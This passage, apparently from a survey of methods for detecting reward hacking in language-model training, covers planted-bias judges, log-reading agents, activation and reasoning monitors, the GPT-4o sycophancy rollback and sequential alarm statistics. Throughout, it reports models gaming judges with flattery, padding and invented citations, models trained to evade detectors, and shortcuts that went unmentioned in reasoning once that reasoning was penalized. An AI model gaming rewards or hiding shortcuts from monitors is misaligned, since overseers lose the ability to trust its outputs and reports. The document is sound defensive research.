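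Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano used such a shortcut on 368 and the larger GPT-5 on only 4. Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, never used one, but a version trained for longer did so 13 times. That number is small, but it fits the idea that more optimization pressure produces more shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the ordinary check and tracked its scores on that check and on the version with renamed objects, each out of 10. The scores rose together until around step 250. Then the ordinary score kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. An operator could have used these two curves to see when the ordinary score stopped tracking quality, without any human judgements. When Helff and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the check with renamed objects, the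 gap stayed near zero.

This test is unusually clear because renaming can't affect whether a rule is right. Few tasks have such an exact symmetry. For example, no comparable edit is guaranteed to leave an essay's quality unchanged. The test also detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train separately by the colours and lengths of its cars, and that list would still pass the test.

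### Shortcuts that survive the changes

A false claim is just as false in a paragraph as in a list, so format variants can't reveal that a judge has believed it. Akter and colleagues confirmed this with three sets of 150 outputs that exploited the judge through their content. The table shows the share of each type that two of their detectors caught:

| Type of gaming | Stress test | Human-correlation detector |
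|---|---|---|
| Format | 76.4% | 48.2% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Flattering agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% |

The full system caught 71–75% of the content-based cases, but mostly because of the detector that uses human scores. Without those scores, an operator would catch little more than the 12–18% that the stress test caught.

The test can also miss stylistic shortcuts if nobody thinks to perturb them. For example, if a chatbot learns to raise its grade by praising the user's question, removing its bullets won't remove the praise. Akter and colleagues tried three kinds of edits they had not used to develop the test: making formal text casual or the reverse, reordering sentences, and adding or removing connecting words such as "however". F1 fell only to 0.709. This suggests that the test doesn't depend on one exact set of edits, but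 the new edits also changed only style.

A model can also learn to evade the test. Akter and colleagues trained models to keep gaming the judge while holding their scores steady under the test's changes. Precision fell to 65.9%, and recall fell to 68.7%, which means the test still caught most cases. These models had a description of the detector, which an ordinary chatbot would not have. But ordinary training could have a similar effect if the operator penalized whatever the test flagged.

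Using the test in training can still be worthwhile. Akter and colleagues responded to alarms by penalizing format, switching judges or removing flagged data, and people then preferred the trained model's answers in 60.4% of comparisons, up from 52.1%. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat questions, this reduced the accuracy the model lost under their changes from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and it also helped with kinds of changes not used in training. However, the model's accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. An operator who trains on some perturbations should keep others for checking.

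Searching for revealing changes works better than using a fixed list. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures when they used an algorithm to search for chess positions with inconsistent ratings as when they used random positions. For judges, *SANE* automates the design of tests for each set of grading instructions, because lists written by people limit which shortcuts a test can find. But an automated search still needs a rule for what should happen to the score, and a wrong rule will produce false alarms.

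To test whether the judge detects errors in content, an operator can make changes that should lower an answer's grade, such as replacing a real citation with an invented one or reversing a conclusion, and check whether the grade falls. This requires no gold label for the original answer, because the operator knows that the edit made it worse. If the grade stays the same, the judge can't be relied on to detect that kind of error, and the operator can't tell from a rising score whether the chatbot is making it more often.

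## Signs in training logs and inside the model

Training logs usually record what the model wrote at each step and how the proxy scored it. An operator can search them for features that become more common as scores rise, without deciding in advance which features to test. Suppose a chatbot praises its own work in 2% of its answers early in training and in 60% later. One such answer is weak evidence, but the trend suggests the proxy has been rewarding self-praise.

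Such a search is hard to evaluate because in an ordinary run nobody knows when the model began to exploit a shortcut. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a judge a bias they chose.

### A judge with a planted bias

CHERRL, their test environment, uses two judges. One grades each output from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The other only checks whether the output has a particular feature, such as self-praise. Training uses the combined score

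proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The researchers can see both parts, while a detector sees only the training steps, prompts, outputs, rubrics and combined scores.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow detailed instructions (VerInstruct) and answer health questions (HealthBench). They planted four biases: towards certain words, a three-part layout, polite closing phrases and self-praise. In six of the eight combinations of task and bias, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the clean score then levelled off or fell while the proxy score kept rising. In the other two, the favoured feature may have been too rare for the model to discover in time.

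To date the onset, the researchers calculated the average gap between the proxy score and the clean score at every step, along with the share of top-scoring outputs (0.99 or higher) in which a pattern-matching program found the shortcut. After smoothing both over five steps, they looked for the first step at which both had reached their thresholds, for example a gap of 0.10 and a share of 20%. Because any thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%. They used the most common resulting step as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest as the bounds of an interval around it.

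| Task and shortcut | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, polite closings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, three-part layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

This definition identifies when the shortcut spreads, which may not be when quality stops improving. The clean score cancels out of the gap, leaving 0.5 times the share of outputs that earn the bonus. A gap of 0.10 therefore means that one output in five earns the bonus, but the clean score could still be rising at that step.

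The clean score is also only a rough measure of quality, since it comes from a language model and training optimizes it along with the bonus. When two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 steps, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Separate tests confirm that exploiting the bias did harm. The model that learned self-praise on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bias and 42.8 before training.

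Some of the harm would not have shown up on a general chat benchmark. After training on VerInstruct, the self-praising model scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the unbiased model. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favors some of the same shortcuts.

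### Why some shortcuts appear sooner

The odds ratios in the table show how strongly each shortcut was associated with good work during the first 60 steps, before the model had begun to exploit any of them. Each ratio is the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful output divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so it is 1 if the shortcut is equally common in both. For example, a ratio of 0.53 could mean that the shortcut appears in 10% of unsuccessful outputs and 5.6% of successful ones.

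Shortcuts with higher ratios tended to be learned sooner, likely because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring output, including features that didn't contribute to the score. If good answers often end politely, a model that learns to answer well will also end politely more often and receive the bonus more often. Self-praise was initially more common in poor answers, so learning to answer well discouraged it.

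The evidence is only six runs, and the order isn't perfect, since the shortcut with the highest ratio had the third-earliest onset. The size of the bonus also mattered, as raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for certain words in health answers from step 133 to step 70. If the pattern holds more widely, though, the earliest shortcuts will often look like a normal part of a good answer, and a person reading the outputs could easily overlook them.

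Most of the shortcuts also spread quickly once the model had found them. Their frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the three-part layout. That layout was harder for the model, which produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. If an operator inspects outputs every few hundred steps, a shortcut could go from rare to common between two inspections.

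### Finding the onset from the log

Wang and colleagues also built a log-reading agent, a language model with tools for reading outputs, counting features and running calculations. It typically compares early and late outputs, guesses a possible shortcut, and counts how often it appears at a range of training steps. It then focuses on the steps where the count rises and checks whether high-scoring outputs contain the shortcut. If no guess passes these checks, the agent can finish without raising an alarm.

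They compared this agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on several language models. They also tested monitors that examined three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time. The table shows how far the estimated onsets fell outside the reference intervals, summed over the six runs.

| Detector | Runs missed | Total distance in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 11 |
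| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 80 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 0 | 86 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 0 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 0 | 329 |
| One-step-at-a-time monitor | 3 | 172 in the other three |
| The same monitor with scores visible | 3 | 255 in the other three |

The best agent's estimates were inside the interval in four runs and five or six steps early in the other two. It cost about five cents per run. Both one-step-at-a-time monitors missed all three health runs, even though they could read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. A polite closing looks suspicious only when compared with earlier steps, where it was rare, and these monitors couldn't make that comparison. They also had much less evidence, because they processed about 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run, compared with 1.7 million for the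 agent.

The agent was better at finding when a shortcut began than at identifying what it was. When the shortcut was adding polite closings to health answers, one version of the agent described it as padding and the other as length. When the shortcut was self-praise in health answers, the version with the larger named model, Qwen3.5-397B, placed the onset within one step of the correct one but described the shortcut as a fixed layout. An operator should therefore read some of the outputs before deciding what to fix.

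The contest did not measure false alarms on healthy runs. All six runs contained a shortcut the model had learned to exploit, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have missed none of them. Wang and colleagues had at least four other runs that could have served as a check, two without a planted bias and two with a planted bias that the model never exploited, but they report no detector results for these. Some detectors did raise alarms far too early in the six runs. Claude Code with Haiku flagged longer answers 302 steps before self-praise began in one run, and with Opus it flagged general formatting 180 steps before the three-part layout took hold.

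The detectors also had the complete log, including outputs from long after the onset, so the results are more useful for choosing which saved version of a model to keep than for stopping a run in time. During training, an operator would have to recognize the shortcut while it was still uncommon.

### A test with an exact checker

For some tasks, a program can calculate the true score of every output, so researchers can see which signs in a log track the real gap between the target and quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used rules that allow or block a software agent's actions based on features such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. A language model had to explain each decision by citing the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features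 determined a decision. The true score is high when an explanation cites those features and no others.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several flawed checkers, and the exact checker scored every output without influencing the training. The true score started at 0.731. These are results from one run with each checker:

| What the checker rewarded | Final true score | Late proxy score | Features cited | Words | Steps with nothing to learn |
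|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.838 | 0.932 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 65 → 54 | 11 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.667 | 1.000 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 65 → 57 | 68 |
| Citing all the relevant features | 0.692 | 1.000 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 70 → 60 | 75 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.714 | 1.000 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 73 → 54 | 137 |
| The true score, with 15% random errors in reading the citations | 0.678 | 0.515 | 5.8 → 4.3 | 71 → 51 | 0 |
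| The true score under outdated rules | 0.875 | 0.619 | 5.0 → 3.3 | 62 → 41 | 16 |
| Citations as read by a language model | 0.865 | 1.000 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 70 → 51 | 26 |

The level of the proxy score was a poor guide to whether the model had improved. It reached 1.000 in three runs where the true score fell and in one where the true score rose by 0.134. When the rules were outdated, the proxy score was low even though the model had improved.

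The number of cited features was more informative. Two of the checkers had no penalty for irrelevant features, and the model learned to cite nearly every feature. An alarm based on length would have missed this, because the explanations got shorter. For the checker that required only enough features, Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted the rise in citations from correlational data collected before that run. An operator with a rubric can look for similar signs by listing the ways an output could get worse without losing points, then counting how often each occurs.

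In ten further runs of that experiment with different models and settings, the citation count rose every time. The true score fell by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.2 originally, and the drop was clearly distinguishable from zero in seven of the ten runs. The count could therefore be used to detect padding, but not to estimate how much harm it did.

Another sign that needs no labels, shown in the last column of the table, is how often all the sampled answers get the same score. At each step, the training method samples eight answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing if all eight score the same. This happened in at least 51 of the 150 steps in every original run where the checker was too generous and the true score fell, and in at most 26 steps in any run where the true score rose. But it never happened with the noisy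 checker, which also did harm, and it can happen simply because a task is easy. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model on simplified versions of real access rules, all eight answers got the same score in 85 of 150 steps even with the exact checker.

They could predict much of the damage before training by testing how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. This selection error was 50% for the checker that looked only at the decision and 21% for the one that asked for enough features, but about 4% for one with outdated rules. In the original runs, the damage roughly followed

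damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with something to learn

where damage is how far the final true score fell short of the score after training with the exact checker. The coefficient β was 1.81 for checkers that tended to score too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. Both coefficients were much smaller in a second implementation, though overly generous checkers still did more damage. The language-model checker initially gave scores well above the true ones, but it usually ranked explanations correctly and did no measurable harm. This fits the earlier point that a proxy can be wrong about every score and still be a good target. Measuring the selection error requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be worse, and an operator can make some by damaging good outputs on purpose.

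### Distance from trusted outputs

An operator who runs the models can also inspect their internal computations. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before reducing it to a score, and similar answers tend to have similar lists. Answers that exploit a shortcut may therefore have very different lists from answers the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that learns an internal representation that keeps information useful for predicting people's preferences and discards as much of the rest as possible. The detector passes answers from the starting model and the current one through InfoRM and measures how far the current model's answers have moved from the starting model's in that representation.

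An earlier version of InfoRM did this with a cluster separation index. It groups the current answers into clusters and finds the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model:

index = sum over clusters of (answers in the cluster × distance to the nearest starting answer)

With 1,000 answers in one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 200. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, it rises to 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 5, or 680. In one run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when a group of outlying answers appeared, and stayed high. The index also grows with the number of answers, so its values are comparable only when that number is the same each time.

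The 2025 version replaces this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the starting answers vary in each direction:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the representation of a new answer, μ is the average representation of the starting answers, and Σ contains their variances and correlations. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions, in which the starting answers have standard deviations of 0.5 and 4. An answer 2 units from the average in both dimensions has D² = (2/0.5)² + (2/4)² = 16.25. An answer 4 units from the average in the second dimension alone is farther away in a straight line, but its D² is only 1, because the starting answers often vary that much in that dimension.

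If the starting answers follow a normal distribution, D² exceeds a known threshold (9.21 with two dimensions) for 1% of them. Miao and colleagues call the share of current answers above this threshold the Mahalanobis outlier probability. With ordinary reward models, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Straight-line distance and cosine distance, which compares only directions, did not clearly separate the two groups of answers.

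GPT-4 labeled answers as exploiting the reward model when it found excessive caution, irrelevant content, or wordy or repetitive text. The results held across four language models and 15 datasets, but they show agreement with GPT-4 about familiar shortcuts. An answer with a false claim that GPT-4 accepted would be labeled normal.

The method also depends on the kind of reward model. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to the answers GPT-4 had flagged. An operator would therefore need preference data to train an InfoRM model, though that model can monitor a chatbot trained against a different reward model. The 1% figure is approximate because Miao and colleagues transform the representations and remove extreme starting answers before fitting the distribution. An operator can check the figure by running the test on fresh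 answers from the starting model.

### Why distance alone is ambiguous

Distance from the starting model can't by itself distinguish improvement from gaming, because both can change the answers. Suppose a chatbot that rarely checked its arithmetic learns during training to check it in every answer. Its answers will change and improve. If it instead learns to claim that it has checked its arithmetic, its answers may change just as much without improving.

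A small distance isn't reassuring either. If 30% of the starting answers ended with a polite offer of further help and that share rose to 90%, each answer would still look familiar. An outlier test on single answers could miss the change, but counting the offers would reveal it. The KL divergence would also register the change, but it wouldn't show whether the change was good, because in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments quality rose and then fell as the divergence grew.

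InfoRM tries to reduce the ambiguity by ignoring differences unrelated to preferences. Some evidence suggests this helps, since answers that GPT-4 labeled normal stayed close to the starting ones even after reinforcement learning. But these were fairly small models learning to be helpful and harmless, and a stronger method might produce good answers unlike any in the preference data. The measure can show that the chatbot is giving kinds of answers on which nobody has tested the reward model, but someone still has to read the outlying answers.

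### Energy loss in the final layer

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look inside the chatbot instead of the reward model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. They define the energy of a list as the sum of its absolute values, and a layer's energy loss as

energy loss = energy of the input − energy of the output

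averaged over the tokens in the answer. If the final layer takes in an energy of 5,000 and puts out 4,200, the loss is 800. If the output later falls to 3,900 for the same input energy, the loss is 1,100.

Energy loss in the final layer rose gradually during reinforcement learning in all the models they tested. It rose more in answers that GPT-4 again judged to be exploiting the reward model. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a greater energy loss lowers the maximum amount of information that an answer can carry about its prompt. This may explain the pattern, since an answer written to score well on a reward model may have little to do with the question. But an answer can stay just as relevant when the maximum falls, and a relevant answer can still be wrong.

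The main difficulty for an operator is deciding how much energy loss is too much, because it also rises when training is going well. An operator could compare answers within the same step and read those with the largest losses, or use earlier runs to choose a threshold. The comparison takes little extra compute because the model already computes these numbers.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* also proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer's energy loss differs from the starting model's. GPT-4 compared answers from an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way with answers from one trained with ordinary RLHF. On prompts that asked for help, it preferred the penalized model's answers 76% of the time and the other model's 7% of the time. Against a model trained with a penalty on KL divergence, the figures were 59% and 11%. Energy loss therefore seems to capture something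 useful that KL divergence misses. However, once training penalizes energy loss, a low value may show only that the penalty is working.

### Monitors trained on activations

InfoRM's outlier test and the energy measure don't require examples of shortcuts. An operator who has such examples can train a classifier to recognize the activations (the numbers inside a model as it processes text) associated with gaming. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*.

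To build a monitor that detects gaming from a model's activations, researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit weak grading. They recorded activations from several layers of both copies and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to tell the two copies apart. For a new answer, the classifier gives a probability of gaming for each token and layer, and the monitor raises an alarm if the average is at least 50%.

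The main test used copies that the classifier had not seen, fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets. GPT-4o labeled each answer as gaming or not, and the table gives the monitor's F1 scores against GPT-4o's labels.

| Shortcut examples in the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
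| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The results for 5% and 10% are the most encouraging, because they come from models that had seen relatively few shortcuts. High scores further down the table are less impressive. If 90% of a model's answers exploit a shortcut, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of about 0.95.

The classifier was trained to label everything from one copy as gaming and everything from the other as normal, so it may partly detect which dataset a model was trained on. Its agreement with GPT-4o on individual answers suggests that it also detects gaming itself. But these models learned shortcuts by copying examples, whereas a chatbot in reinforcement learning discovers its own, and a monitor trained on known shortcuts might not detect a new one.

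An operator could run such a monitor on a fixed set of prompts every few hundred steps and track the average probability. In the experiment, this average generally rose with the share of shortcut examples, although it levelled off for Qwen. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the signal was strongest near the start of Llama's output and towards the end of Qwen's, so a monitor that read only the start could work for Llama but fail for Qwen.

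### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. Sometimes a model describes a shortcut in that reasoning, but it can also use one without mentioning it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes a test for unmentioned shortcuts, based on the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than solving the problem.

The test cuts the reasoning off at different points and measures how much reward the model can already earn. Suppose a model solving a hard maths problem earns average rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning. The overall average is 0.48. If the problem's ID number contains the answer and the model uses it, the model might earn 0.9 at every point, raising the average to 0.9. The paper measures the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and a large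 area suggests that most of the reasoning was unnecessary.

In mathematics, the test performed more than 65% better at detection than the strongest monitor that read the reasoning, a 72-billion-parameter model. In coding, it performed more than 30% better than a 32-billion-parameter monitor. The test needs only the proxy reward, so an operator can run it without gold labels. But the curve is also high for easy problems and for problems whose solutions the model has memorized. Comparing the curve with the starting model's on the same problems would help with easy problems, but not with solutions the model learned during training.

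The test is probably less useful when a judge grades open-ended writing. A chatbot could think carefully about a medical question and then add self-praise to its answer. Cutting the reasoning short would make the medical advice worse and lower the score, so the curve would look normal even though the self-praise had inflated the final grade.

Detectors that read a model's reasoning can also come to depend on it. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector on recordings of AI agents working at a command line, taken from a benchmark that labels which agents earned their reward by exploiting the task. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean recordings, the detector caught 83% of the exploits. With the agents' written reasoning removed, the same detector caught 8.5%. A new detector trained only on the commands and their results caught 23%, often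 because the agent had searched for the files used to check its work.

The 83% may overstate how well the detector works. These agents had been told to cheat, and a language model had then removed references to cheating from their reasoning. The clean recordings had not been rewritten this way, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize the rewriting. Large language models acting as judges did better than the detector without the reasoning, but the share of exploits they caught still fell from 62% to 44%.

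A model's written reasoning is most useful as evidence when training doesn't penalize what the model reveals there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. According to figures quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

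An operator who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was getting much better. But if the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features typical of them did, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. At the end of the affected run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts it took, so a person reading its reasoning could have found many of them.

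## Turning weak signs into an alarm

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It finished the rollout on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch:

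| Sign | Reading before launch | Why it was weak evidence about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour | None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement |
| A/B test on a small group of users | Users seemed to like the new model | People often like being agreed with |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | They were vague, and some worried more about tone and style |

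The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups would probably do well on that test even if its answers were getting worse. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

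OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it released the update because users had responded well. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that AI researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feelings. But tests of mathematics and coding barely measure flattery, so even a hundred good scores on them were not a reason to override the testers' doubts.

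OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

Such a veto can block a good update, because testers can be wrong too. Lambert points out that models often feel odd, and that it is hard to tell what is wrong with them. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. The more often they did, the weaker their unease was as evidence against this one.

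### When most alarms are false

The same issue arises for automated detectors. The paper on the Evaluator Stress Test reports that its full system catches 78.6% of gamed outputs, and that the false-alarm rate is 6.2% when the test's rewrites preserve the meaning. Suppose a detector has both of these rates and checks 10,000 outputs:

| | If 17% are gamed | If 1% are gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed outputs | 1,700 | 100 |
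| Correct alarms | 1,336 | 79 |
| Legitimate outputs | 8,300 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 515 | 614 |
| **Share of alarms that are correct** | **72%** | **11%** |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But when gaming is rare, legitimate outputs are so numerous that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. This problem is worst at the start, when gaming is rarest and an operator would most like to catch it.

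The share of outputs flagged is more useful than any one flag. If a share p of outputs is gamed, the detector should flag

0.786p + 0.062(1 − p)

of them. That is 6.9% of outputs when 1% are gamed and 9.8% when 5% are. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the difference is more than three standard errors, so an operator who knows the usual rate can tell that something has changed without knowing which flags are correct. But the flagged share would rise by the same amount if gaming stayed at 1% and a harmless change of style raised the false-alarm rate to 9.1%. Someone has to read a few flagged outputs to find out which has happened.

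A few signs produce almost no false alarms. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of 47 contract-review tests, one of which mistakenly required an AI agent to report a full stop as a fatal compliance violation. An honest analysis would fail that test, so a perfect score on the set is a reason for alarm. An operator could plant a test like this on purpose to catch an agent that has learned the expected answers, though it would miss one that has learned to write answers the judge overrates.

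### Watching a sign over time

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can detect a small, lasting rise that doesn't stand out in any single reading. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects the monitoring of language models to this field of statistics, which goes back to work by Page in 1954. After each reading, the operator calculates

new sum = max(0, old sum + reading − usual level − allowance)

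and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. The allowance keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. Suppose a detector usually flags 7% of outputs, with a standard deviation of 1 point between readings. The operator sets the allowance at 0.5 and the limit at 4:

| Reading | Outputs flagged (%) | Reading − 7 − 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
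| 4 | 6.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 7.9 | +0.4 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 8.6 | +1.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 7.4 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 8.8 | +1.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 8.5 | +1.0 | **4.5** |

The alarm goes off at reading 10, although every reading was less than two standard deviations above the usual level. The sum was last at zero after reading 4, so the rise probably began around reading 5. This estimate helps in choosing which saved version of a model to restore.

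If the readings are independent and normally distributed, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 340 readings, and it takes about eight readings to detect a one-point rise. A limit of 5 reduces false alarms to about one in 940 readings, but detection takes about two readings longer. Some such trade-off is unavoidable. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that no detector can beat certain lower bounds on the delay, and that CUSUM approaches these bounds as false alarms become rarer.

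The chart needs a record of normal behaviour but no examples of failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits CUSUM alarms for AI agents using only healthy runs. During training, an operator could use the first few hundred steps as the healthy period, assuming the model hasn't found a shortcut by then.

Many teams simply run an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent looks. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran such a test after every new observation to compare a judge's scores with human labels. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any fixed-sample test will eventually raise a false alarm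 if repeated for long enough.

Li and Farran both use a different kind of test that allows unlimited looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the detector's flags have become more common, at odds that would be fair if they hadn't. With a usual rate of 7%, one fair bet multiplies the gambler's money by 2.86 after each flagged output and by 0.86 after each unflagged one, because

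0.07 × 2.86 + 0.93 × 0.86 = 1

If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An operator who waits until then to raise the alarm therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often they look. If the flagged share rises to 20%, the gambler reaches $20 after about 33 outputs on average. Detecting a rise to 10% would take smaller bets and more outputs.

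These guarantees still hold only if the readings behave as the test assumes when nothing is wrong. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran detectors with a related guarantee on real forecasting data, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold. The paper recommends reporting how often an alarm goes off on clean data, which is good advice for any of the methods here.

### Harmful changes without labels

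Data can change without making a model less accurate, so *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to raise an alarm only when the model's errors increase. The method trains a second model to estimate the first one's error on each input. It uses old labelled data to choose a cut-off for these estimates, so that few of the inputs above it actually had low errors. It then tracks the share of new inputs above the cut-off.

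Suppose 10% of the old inputs were above the cut-off, including 2% by mistake, so the method had correctly identified high errors on 8%. If 16% of new inputs are above it, the method subtracts the same 2% and estimates that high errors have risen to 14%. It raises an alarm once the increase is too large to be sampling error, after adjusting for repeated checks.

The subtraction is valid only if mistaken flags haven't become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their data. Optimization could cause a larger one, for example if a chatbot starts writing good answers in a style that the error model wrongly flags. It is probably worse if the chatbot learns shortcuts that the error model also fails to flag. The assumption would still hold, so false alarms wouldn't increase, but the method would miss the harm.

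The error model doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests on artificial shifts, the error models explained only 10–26% of the variation in errors. The method still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different US states and years, it caught 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average estimated error caught 1% of them.

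In the census test, the shift began at observation 3,300, and the method took about 430 more observations, on average, to detect it. Part of the delay comes from averaging over everything since monitoring began. If the share of high errors doubled from 10% to 20% at that point, the running average would reach only about 11% after another 430 observations. An operator should probably restart the average with each new version of a model, although each restart is another chance for a false alarm.

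A few labels can replace the assumption about mistaken flags. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* needs some true labels in each round of monitoring, but its limit on false alarms holds no matter how badly a model labels the rest. Suppose a judge finds defects in 4% of 10,000 outputs. People also check a random 200 of these and find defects in 9%, while the judge finds them in 5% of the same 200. The corrected estimate for the whole set is 4% + (9% − 5%) = 8%.

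### Combining signs

Two signs are much stronger evidence than one if their errors differ. When 1% of outputs are gamed, an alarm from the detector described above has an 11% chance of being correct. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors also flags the output, the chance rises to 62%. If the second detector is a near copy of the first, the chance stays at about 11%.

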